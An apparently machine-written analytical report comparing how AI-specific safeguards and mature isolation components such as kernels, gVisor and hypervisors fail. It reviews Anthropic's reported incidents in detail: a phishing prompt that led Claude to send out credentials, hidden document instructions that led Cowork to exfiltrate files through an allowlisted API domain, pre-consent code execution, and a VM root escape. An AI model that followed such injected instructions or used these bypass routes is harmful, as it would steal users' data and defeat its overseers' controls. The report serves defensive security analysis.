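# How well new AI-specific safeguards hold up next to long-hardened security components

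## The parts of an AI system's defences and the ways they fail

AI agents are AI models that use tools to run commands, read and write files, and contact other computers over a network. The companies that build and use agents restrict them with two kinds of software. Some of it is new and exists only because of AI, such as classifiers that look for malicious requests and small programs that filter an agent's network traffic. The rest, mainly operating-system kernels and the hypervisors that run virtual machines, has separated ordinary programs from one another for years. Few people can review security code, so it matters which kind fails more often in real deployments.

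In May 2026, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *How we contain Claude across products* that standard isolation components had held in every deployment they described, but the company's own code around those components had shown flaws. They advised other developers to be wary of custom components.

Testing that claim requires knowing which part failed, how it failed, and what the parts protect against. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries define an agentic system as one or more agents built on an AI model, together with the tools, outside data, memory and planning steps that let the model pursue a goal without continuous human intervention. An agent that misreads a document may use whatever permissions its user has to delete a folder or email it to a stranger, while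 a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives a wrong answer.

An AI system can cause harm because the user asks for something harmful, because the model takes a harmful step nobody requested, or because an outside attacker uses prompt injection. In prompt injection, text that reaches the model as data, or as a request that a deceived user pastes in, makes the model act against the user's interest. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the outside text in one combined prompt. Current language models do not rigorously separate the two, according to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025).

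### An attack, layer by layer

Suppose a freight company asks an AI agent to compare price quotations from its suppliers, saved in one folder. One of the files contains instructions to find the company's customer list and send it to an outside address. The instructions are in white text on a white background, which Microsoft (2025) gives as an example of how attackers hide instructions from users. Depending on the product, up to five layers of defence could stop this attack.

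A classifier is the first part of the system that can detect an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One scans whatever the agent's tools return, before the agent receives it, and attaches a warning if the text looks like a hijacking attempt. The other checks what the agent is about to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the contents of files or the agent's own explanations, so neither of those can sway its decision. Plain file reads skip this check because they change nothing. In the freight company's case, the action classifier would receive the user's request for a price comparison and the agent's proposed upload of a customer list, but not the white paragraph, and it would have to detect the mismatch between the request and the upload. It can err by letting a dangerous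 action through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm), and in practice reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

The next part is the permission prompt, which requires the user to approve a risky command before it runs. It fails when users approve commands out of habit. Users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands with little scrutiny. In August 2026 Anthropic made the action classifier the default approver on its individual and team subscription plans. For those users the classifier and the permission prompt are now a single layer, so a harmful command that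 the classifier misses gets past both. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, still asks the user for approval unless someone switches on a reviewer model, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

A command that goes ahead runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, write and contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network, because a hijacked agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access can break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway. How much the sandbox helps the freight company depends on where the customer list is stored and how strictly the sandbox limits reading. If the agent is confined to the quotations folder, it can't read a list stored elsewhere, but it can read a copy that somebody saved in that folder. Claude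 Code's sandbox generally allows reading but restricts writing and network access, so its protection against theft depends mainly on the network rules.

Sandboxes rely for much of their strength on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs ask the kernel for access to these through system calls. Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters those calls. A developer lists the ones a program needs, and the kernel rejects the others. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, but the developer has to add the sandbox's other protections. The permitted calls still go to the same kernel that runs everything else on the machine, so an attacker who exploits one bug there can take over the whole computer.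 gVisor is a substitute kernel that handles a program's system calls itself and passes none of them straight through to the real kernel. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code, according to gVisor's developers.

The upload now needs network access. In a common design, the sandbox has no direct connection, and all outgoing traffic must pass through an egress proxy, a program that blocks traffic to any destination not on its allowlist. The attack ends here if the white paragraph names an address that isn't on the allowlist, but the traffic may well get through if it names a service that the company uses every day.

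Some products run the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and separates them from the host computer. Virtual machines use a lot of computing resources, but gVisor's developers call them the "gold standard" of isolation. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that a virtual machine's strength depends largely on how much supporting code the host exposes to it, and that some of this code is more complex than a simple system call. The hypervisor does nothing against the white paragraph and was not designed to. It stops code from escaping into the host, but the customer list would leave through the network connection that the company gave the virtual machine.

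### Four classes of component

This report divides the software that defends an AI system into four classes. *Model-based safeguards* are classifiers, guardrail models and model-based approvers, which judge inputs, outputs or actions and have an error rate. *Custom components* are ordinary deterministic software newly written around an AI system, such as an allowlist proxy that a company writes for its agent, or the code that loads the agent's configuration or shares files with it. Both of these classes count as AI-specific safeguards. *Hardened primitives* are basic isolation mechanisms that people have attacked and repaired for years, such as kernel process isolation, seccomp, gVisor and hypervisors. *General-purpose products* are mature software built for another job that ends up as part of a security boundary. For example, a package server, which stores software libraries for download,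 becomes part of the boundary when it is the only machine that an agent may contact. A person who clicks "approve" is not in any of these classes.

The classifier and the proxy are both new, but they fail differently. A proxy is conventional code, so a reviewer can find the faulty line and fix that hole permanently. A classifier has no such line to correct. Retraining it on one attack makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but some other wording may still get through. Microsoft's engineers separate deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. The guarantee covers only the attack that the rule describes, and it holds only if the code is correct.

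Fixed rules also lack context. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that sends an e-mail after reading a document. The user may have asked for a summary by e-mail, or an attacker may be stealing the contents, and it is hard to write a simple rule that distinguishes the two. Google therefore uses both fixed rules and models it trains to spot attacks, and accepts that the models will sometimes miss new ones.

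Age is also a poor guide to the reliability of hardened primitives. gVisor reimplements the Linux system-call interface from scratch, so its code is newer than the interface. Seccomp is a mature mechanism, but each developer writes a new filter for it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the biggest mistake to avoid is checking a system call's number without checking the processor architecture, because the same number can stand for different calls on different architectures. When a sandbox fails for this reason, the fault is in the developer's filter, even if investigators attribute it to seccomp.

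According to the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the line between AI and non-AI security risks is disappearing, and organisations should manage both within their existing security frameworks. That is sensible advice for running a security team, but it does not help anyone decide which code to review first.

### Five ways to fail

The simplest kind of failure is a *defect*, where a part does not meet its own specification. For example, a proxy has a defect if it misreads an address it should refuse and lets the traffic through. Dirty Cow was a defect in the Linux kernel, a timing bug that let an ordinary program gain control of memory belonging to the system.

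A part with a *wrong specification* works as designed, but harm still results. For example, an allowlist permits a file-storage service, and the agent sends files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic has reported a very similar case in one of its own products. The idea is older than AI agents. In 2012 the US standards agency NIST sorted vulnerabilities into software flaws, security configuration issues and software feature misuse, where a feature that works as intended also offers a way to compromise the system.

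Outsiders often can't tell whether a part has a defect or was specified wrongly, because they don't know what it was supposed to do. In a blog post about Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

In a *misconfiguration*, the software is sound but someone chose the wrong setting. For example, Codex runs commands without network access by default, but a user who turns the network on without also turning on the network proxy gives those commands unrestricted outbound access. Incomplete or outdated allowlists are also misconfigurations, and the six agencies warn that they can leave an agent with access beyond its intended privileges. A faulty rule, such as an overly broad allowlist entry, is a misconfiguration if a customer added it and a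 wrong specification if the maker shipped it as part of the design.

A *missing patch* is an available fix that the operator has not installed. Security teams track such fixes through CVEs, which are numbered public records of individual software vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when somebody finds or uses it, so an attack through one counts as a defect. If the same attack happens a month after the fix comes out, it counts as a missing patch, and much of the responsibility has moved from the maker to the operator.

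CVE records cover these failures unevenly. When a company misconfigures its software, the mistake is not a flaw in the software itself and normally gets no CVE number. For AI models, the maker also has to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft counts a prompt injection only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. The same hidden instructions could therefore count as a vulnerability in an agent that can send e-mail but not in a chatbot that can only summarise.

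The last way a safeguard can fail is *absence*, which means somebody switched it off or never installed it. Codex has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, which OpenAI marks as not recommended. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. No measured miss rate reflects those sessions, because the classifier isn't running in them. Attackers can also cause absence. gVisor's developers give the example of an exploit in the software that launches containers, which could make it start a container without gVisor.

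Misses by model-based safeguards, such as classifiers, fit this scheme awkwardly. If a maker promises that its safeguard will catch most attacks, a single miss does not break that promise. Strictly, the safeguard is defective only if its miss rate is worse than the maker stated, and a single incident is weak evidence of that rate.

### Assigning the blame

In a hypothetical incident, the attack on the freight company succeeds. The classifier passes every command. The proxy blocks the outside address, so the agent, still following the white paragraph, turns to the company's mail server, which an administrator had put on the allowlist so that the agent could send delivery notices to colleagues. The server should accept only internal recipients from the agent's machine, but a flaw lets outside ones through. The server's maker had published a fix six weeks earlier, but nobody installed it. The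 agent emails the customer list out as an attachment. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and the attack never touches the hypervisor. Afterwards, the company takes the mail server off the allowlist.

| Rule for assigning blame | Component | Class | Way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest safeguard that could have stopped the attack | Classifier | Model-based safeguard | A miss |
| The last safeguard that could have stopped it | Mail server | General-purpose product | Missing patch |
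| The part that the company changed afterwards | Proxy's allowlist | Custom component | Misconfiguration |

Each rule is defensible. A buyer comparing classifiers has good reason to look at the earliest missed chance, and an engineer who has to prevent a repeat will look at what needs changing. But a researcher who tallied many such incidents by the earliest missed chance would conclude that model-based safeguards are the weak point. The same researcher would blame mature software if they tallied by the last missed chance, and would find support for Anthropic's warning about custom components if they tallied by the repair. Counting a failure against every part that the attack got past avoids the choice, but it makes whichever class supplies the most layers look the worst.

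Most tallies would count the hypervisor as having held, although the attack never tested it. Attackers with an easier way out have little reason to attack a hypervisor, so one with no recorded breaches may be strong or may just not have been attacked. Telling which requires cases in which someone did attack the hypervisor, either in earnest or as a test.

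## Why older security code is expected to hold up better

Security engineers preferred small, well-worn protective code long before AI agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, starting with economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible". *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. This matters more for protective code than for most software because ordinary use doesn't reveal flaws in protective code. People who use a word processor run into its bugs, but hardly anyone who uses an egress proxy honestly will try to trick it into passing forbidden traffic. Somebody has to search for those bugs deliberately, which is easier to do thoroughly in a thousand lines of code than in a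 million.

Cryptographers have a related rule against writing your own cryptography for real use. Designers learn little from failing to break their own cipher, since they would already have fixed any weakness they could see. Years of failed attacks by other people are much better evidence that a cipher is secure, and a new cipher has no such record. Keeping the design secret is no substitute for that testing. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows the design and lacks only the key, as Anderson (2005) notes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

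The two rules can conflict for AI systems, because economy of mechanism favours a short new proxy over a huge old kernel, while the cryptographers' rule favours the kernel. Which rule should take priority depends partly on how fast flaws disappear from code as it ages.

### Flaws in ageing code

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced the vulnerabilities reported in it between May 1998 and November 2005. They combined the project's own security page with four public databases, then read old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period.

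Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. But the median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to find, and a statistical model fitted to the reports implied that about a third of them were still undiscovered after seven and a half years.

The old code had no fewer reported flaws per line than the new code. It accounted for 62% of the flaws, about what its size would predict, since at least 61% of the final version was original, unaltered lines. By the end of the study, people had reported 8.6 flaws per million lines of original code, and between zero and 33 per million in the code that later versions added. The newest versions look better than they were because people had had little time to find their flaws. The highest rate was in version 2.4, which introduced the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for managing encryption keys. Those two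 additions contained five of its fourteen flaws. Ozment and Schechter suggest that new security features draw extra attention from people looking for flaws, and an agent's proxy or sandbox is also a new security feature.

The same figures show how much a program's size affects its number of flaws. At version 2.4's rate, a thousand-line proxy would have about a 3% chance of containing a reported flaw, whereas the original ten million lines of OpenBSD contained 87. The comparison makes the proxy look safer than it is, because many flaws in an operating system don't help an attacker escape a sandbox, but almost any flaw in a proxy's filtering opens a way through the boundary. Most companies are also less careful than OpenBSD's developers.

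Not everyone accepted that software runs out of flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter replied that the database behind that result did not reliably record when flaws first appeared. Neither side measured how hard people were searching, so a falling count might only mean that fewer people were looking. A longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code, which suggests that the improvement came from repairing old code.

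Dating flaws by hand limits a study to small samples. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, automated the dating for 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium. Their program started from the change that fixed a flaw, looked up when developers had last edited the lines in and around it, and took a weighted average of those dates. They checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known. The estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average, and the error for a single flaw was often two years or more, so the method is useful only for averages.

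Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws lived for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, before developers fixed them, with a median of 1,078 days. The average was 758 days in Chromium and 3,169 in tcpdump, a network-monitoring tool. The lifetimes closely fit an exponential curve, as they would if a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next year didn't depend on its age. In most of the projects they compared by year, the flaws were getting older as the code got older. But the flawed code was younger than the code as a whole, and in Chromium the gap was widening. The researchers read this as a sign that the oldest parts of some projects are maturing. They thought it unlikely that the explanation was nobody looking for flaws in very old code.

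Google (2024) used these lifetimes to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The estimate comes from a formula, not a direct count. If flaws decay exponentially with an average lifetime of L years, their density falls by a factor of e^(t/L) after t years. Over five years, the four-year average from Alexopoulos and colleagues gives a factor of 3.4, and the 2.5-year average that Google uses for its own projects gives 7.4. However, lifetimes are known only for flaws that somebody has found. If code also contains many flaws that people almost never find, the density of flaws falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

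Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) gives a direct but cruder count, reporting that about half of Android's memory-safety bugs were less than a year old. These bugs are errors in how a program handles memory, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. They are easy to make in C and C++, while Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them.

The choice of programming language can matter more than age. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a historical density of about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines in Android's C and C++ code. The figure for Rust was 0.2, based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if five years of repairs cut the C and C++ figure by a factor of 7.4, it would still be hundreds of times higher than Rust's. A team that writes a new proxy in Rust therefore avoids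 most of one large class of flaws, but Rust does not stop the proxy from misreading an address or following a badly designed rule.

### The honeymoon

All these studies count flaws that people have found, so a program that nobody has attacked has a count of zero. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied what happens just after a program comes out, using 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. For each release, they compared the time until somebody publicly reported the first exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

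In 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait for the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this early quiet period the honeymoon. If people found the easiest flaws first, we would expect the opposite, with the first flaw turning up quickly and each later one taking longer. The honeymoon is only a tendency, and if people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would still be longer in about half of all releases by chance.

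Clark and colleagues argue that attackers need time to learn how a program works. Releases whose first flaw was new to that version had a honeymoon ratio almost twice that of releases whose first flaw came from older code. A program's early record can be misleading. People reported 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year, but 119 in a single year about six years after its release.

Clark and colleagues also warn against reusing old code, contrary to the cryptographers' rule, because attackers have had longer to study it. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unnoticed through at least one previous release. But most of the code in a new release is inherited. Each OpenBSD version in Ozment and Schechter's study contained only 2% to 14% new or altered lines. If the packages in the honeymoon study changed at a similar pace, then perhaps a tenth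 of the code contained nearly a quarter of the first flaws, and the new code was worse than the old. Major releases of commercial software may well change more than that, so the 77% figure doesn't settle whether old code is safer.

The ageing studies are mostly about how many flaws remain in code, while the honeymoon study is about how soon other people find them. New code can have many flaws even if none have been reported. An agent's proxy that has gone three months without a reported flaw has done no better than the median release in Clark and colleagues' sample.

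A security component can also go decades without a published attack if it receives very little hostile testing. Banks use special cryptographic processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. Anderson recounts that these had been around for some 20 years, and that few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

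### Why the surviving flaws are hard to find

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) uses a mathematical model to explain why testing helps and why it helps so slowly. In the model, testers run random tests on a large program and fix every bug that causes a failure. Each bug has its own rate E, the share of tests that trigger it, and its chance of surviving t tests is e^(−Et). After a thousand tests, a bug that one test in a hundred triggers has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining, while a bug that one test in 100,000 triggers has a 99% chance. The bugs that remain after long testing are therefore mostly those that tests rarely trigger.

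When some bugs are much harder to find than others, a program's failure rate after testing for time t is roughly k/t, where k depends on the program's initial quality and the scope of the tests. This is the sum of many exponentials, one for each bug, that fall at different rates. Doubling the testing time therefore only halves the failure rate, whereas the rate would fall exponentially if every bug were equally easy to find. A system that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. Measurements on IBM's mainframe operating systems match the k/t pattern.

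The model also covers programs that combine tested and untested parts. Each part adds to the total failure rate, but parts that have had more testing add less, so the newest code soon accounts for most of the failures. A company that runs its agent in gVisor behind a proxy it wrote last month should expect most failures to come from the proxy.

A real attack can cause more failures than random testing would. In the model, code that seldom runs gets little testing but also causes few failures, and the two effects cancel out. They don't cancel out under attack, because an attacker can choose to run that code over and over.

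A made-up example shows how the sorting works. A program starts with 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. People find and fix half of the remaining easy flaws each year, but take 20 years to find and fix half of the hard ones. After ten years, about 0.1 easy flaws and 7 hard ones remain. Somebody then invents a search method that finds half of a program's hard flaws in a year, and tries it on this program and on a new one that still has all its flaws.

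| Program | Flaws remaining | Found in the next year with the old methods | Found in the next year with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years old | about 7 | about 0.3 | about 3.5 |
| New | 100 | about 45 | about 50 |

The old program is still far safer, with about a fourteenth as many flaws for the new method to find. But its maintainers get about twelve times as many reports as the old methods would have produced, while the new program's developers get only a tenth more. The model predicts a sudden burst of discoveries in a mature program when search methods improve, so such a burst does not show that the program is worse than a new one. Using AI models to search for flaws in kernels and hypervisors is one such new method.

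The ten years matter in this example only because people spent them searching for flaws. A program that nobody examined during that decade would still have all 100, like the banks' processors before 2000. The flaws that remain after a search are hard to find for the people who have searched so far, but not necessarily for others. Brady and colleagues observe that when a new tester takes over a program that another has finished testing, the new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly.

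Within a single project, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw, such as memory errors and failures to check input, and they suggest that people find flaws in random order. This conflicts with the account above, because if all flaws were equally hard to find, those left in old code would be no harder to find than those already fixed. Comparing types can't settle the question, since each type may contain both easy and hard flaws. The exponential curve is stronger evidence for random order, because a mixture of easy and hard flaws should produce more very old ones than a single exponential does. But their data exclude undiscovered flaws, which are the ones the model is about.

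Their own case study fits the model better. Fuzzers are programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. A researcher fuzzing the Linux kernel's USB code reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. A different fuzzing technique then found more in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively.

A component's age is only a rough guide to how secure it is. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, suggested asking who has audited a product, how extensively, and how complex its known flaws are. The mail server Sendmail had a long history of bugs, but its recent ones were intricate and hard to spot. Christey considered this a better guide to its current security than the number of past bugs. By that standard, a hypervisor in which skilled attackers now find only intricate flaws is probably more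 secure than a new proxy with no known flaws.

### Why a classifier does not follow this curve

The model assumes that a program starts with a limited number of bugs and that developers trace each failure to a bug and remove it. Ordinary software fits these assumptions closely enough. Some repairs fail, but the curve keeps much the same shape if, say, 85% of them work. Developers can also rerun automated tests to check that old bugs have not come back.

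A classifier has no such list of bugs to fix, because there are practically unlimited ways to word a malicious request. Blocking one wording that got through leaves almost as many as before. A retrained classifier may also miss text it used to stop, and rerunning old attacks only shows whether it still stops those attacks.

A classifier can still improve a great deal if its maker uses a more capable model or collects better training examples, including some from attacks on it. But these gains come from retraining and do not build up with each repair as they do in a kernel. A new version can also be worse than the old one against some kinds of attack, so earlier versions' years of service are weak evidence about the current one. Users need to know the current version's miss rate, which must be measured anew against attackers who adapt to it.

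The code around a classifier, such as the part that decides which commands it checks, is ordinary software and does age normally.

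## What Anthropic reported about its own products

AI agents are too new for long-term studies like those of OpenBSD, so much of the evidence about their safeguards comes from case reports. In one of these, a May 2026 post, Anthropic's engineers describe how three products confine Claude, what went wrong and what they changed.

In its post, Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into how likely it is to cause damage and how much damage it could do. Better models and classifiers reduce the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. A developer can limit the damage by having a person supervise the agent or by restricting what the agent can reach. Most of the post is about restricting access, which has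 taken most of Anthropic's engineering effort and produced many of its most surprising failures.

### Three products, three boundaries

Claude.ai, the company's chat service, can also run code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the main dangers are that the code could attack Anthropic's own systems or another customer's session. Most of the security work before launch was traditional, such as configuring networks and setting up authentication between internal services. Because gVisor and seccomp already had long track records, the engineers focused their review on the newer parts they had built around them.

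Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and needs access to files, a command line and the network to be useful. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic expected developers to be able to judge these requests, but approval fatigue set in within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, according to the May post; Anthropic reported a figure of 97% in August.

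Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's isolation features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can read files and write within the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Since the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, most commands can run without approval, and the number of approval prompts fell by 84%. Fewer prompts make the product more convenient, and would also make it safer if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but the August approval rate gives no sign that they do.

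Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They let it work and step in when it goes off track. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in teams. A process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run without the sandbox.

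Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work. Anthropic did not expect its users to be able to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that they could not remove with a click. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies. Passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine, and the only parts of the host meant to be visible from inside were a folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder.

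Even this design needed custom code to share the files. Administrators can restrict which folders users share, and Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Anthropic warns that such code must work out where a shortcut inside the folder leads before checking whether that location is allowed. Otherwise the agent can use a shortcut to reach files outside the folder.

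When the all-in-one virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, onto the host computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. The engineers judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confined any code the agent ran. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a help page for administrators, the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages, under a permission system built into the application. For those actions, this custom system had replaced the hypervisor as the security boundary.

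By October 2026 Cowork ran in the cloud by default. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Rieseberg explained that people disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. Anthropic therefore moved Cowork's boundary twice in its first year because of practical complaints, and a hypervisor's long security record helps protect only the work that a product's designers leave inside it.

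### Project settings that ran before consent

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code shows a prompt to confirm that they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the developer had agreed. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup. Those settings can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, so a stranger's project could run commands on the developer's computer before the prompt appeared.

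In October 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published a record of one of these early-execution flaws, *CVE-2025-59536*. The record rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.0.111 as vulnerable. Most users got the fix through automatic updates. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, showed in *Caught in the Hook* that attackers could also use malicious project settings to steal a developer's API key, the secret code that gives a program access to a customer's Anthropic account.

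The flaws were in a custom component, the code that loads settings. The consent prompt appeared only after the code had run, so it offered no protection. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making the code wait for the user to accept the prompt before using the project's settings. The three flaws were so similar that they seem to come from one mistaken assumption, that files already on the developer's computer were safe to read. Anthropic now advises developers to treat such files as they would a request from the internet.

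The trust check later failed again for a different reason. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 decided whether a folder was already trusted partly from unvalidated information inside the folder. A hostile project could therefore skip the prompt if its author knew or guessed the location of a folder the victim had already trusted. The flaw first appeared in version 2.1.63, so a code change had opened a new way around the prompt, rather than an old repair failing. We would expect this from the ageing studies when code is still changing, and it is a reason to review a custom component again whenever its developers alter it.

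### The phishing exercise

In February 2026 a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee and asked for help running a task in Claude Code. The email included a ready-to-paste prompt that mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent them in 24 of those runs.

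With so few runs, the true success rate of that prompt could be between about 80% and 99%, but even the low end is high enough that the first success wasn't luck. The figure doesn't measure how often phishing prompts work in general, because the test used a single prompt that had already fooled someone.

Anthropic reported that its model-based safeguards depend on the user's intent, and that a classifier had nothing unusual to catch in this attack because the user had supplied the instructions. The action classifier that now approves commands for many Claude Code users has a related weakness, because it relies on the user's messages, and here the user's message was the attacker's text.

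Still, "nothing unusual" seems too strong. A command that sends stored credentials to an unknown address is suspicious no matter who asks for it, and a classifier could block it, though it would sometimes also block developers with a good reason to move credentials. Anthropic also remarks that a human contractor would have followed the same script, and many would, but the exercise did not test any contractors.

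The post concludes that only limits on file and network access would have reliably stopped the theft. Claude Code's sandbox, with its default settings, would have blocked the upload but not necessarily stopped Claude from reading the credentials. Anthropic did not report whether the employee's copy was running the sandbox. If it was off, the model-based safeguards missed the theft and a stronger safeguard was absent. If it was on, someone must have allowed more network access than the default or let the command run outside the sandbox.

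Staff then shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, which could have caused a second problem because some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. After someone pointed this out, the team added marker text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files leaving through an approved domain

The failure that Anthropic calls its most consequential involved Cowork's egress proxy. The proxy's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs in order to work. But the API also stores files for anyone with an account. In the reported case, a document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded the user's other files to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on its list.

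The post's account of the incident states, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A few paragraphs later, it says the custom allowlist proxy "was the piece that failed". Both descriptions are reasonable. The proxy enforced exactly the rule it had been given, but the rule was wrongly specified because it restricted where data could go and did not restrict whose account could receive it.

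This makes the case weaker evidence against custom code than it appears. A proxy with twenty years of testing behind it would also have let the files out if Anthropic had given it the same list. More testing would have removed faults in how the proxy read addresses, but Anthropic's proxy already read them correctly.

Anthropic's warning still holds in a narrower form. A hypervisor enforces the same rule for every customer, that code inside a virtual machine can't touch the host, and attackers have tested that rule everywhere. But even a company that buys a mature proxy has to write its own list of the destinations an agent may contact, and nobody else has tested that list.

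Anthropic's engineers used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now think of each entry as granting the agent every function available at that address, a lesson summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Suppose a company allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can download software libraries. The same site lets anyone with an account upload files, publish pages and post comments, so the company has also given its agent several ways to send data to strangers. A reviewer can look for this problem by checking whether outsiders could hold an account at each address on the list. They can at most popular online services, but usually not on a company's internal test server.

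### The repair

Anthropic fixed the problem with another custom proxy. It intercepts requests to the company's API and passes only those that carry that virtual machine's session token, a temporary credential, so a request that uses an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

The proxy has to be close to the agent because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. The engineers had little choice but to write it themselves, since no off-the-shelf product would track which token belonged to which session. The old rule only looked up a name in a list, but the proxy must read each request, find the credential and compare it with the right one. The repair closed a known hole, but by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of keeping protective code simple, the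 added code also created more room for mistakes.

The proxy's position inside the virtual machine is also a risk. Anthropic reports that two of the six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine would survive an agent gaining root, which is full control of the virtual machine's operating system. A proxy inside the machine presumably isn't one of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers disclosed an attack in July 2026 in which the agent gained root and could then read files all over the host Mac. The May post had described everything outside the shared folders as invisible.

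The newer cloud version puts its outgoing proxy outside the sandbox, so an agent that takes over its sandbox can no longer take over the proxy as well. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a mandatory proxy that code in the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. Network access is also off by default for enterprise customers. Neither change prevents a badly chosen allowlist entry.

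### An earlier warning

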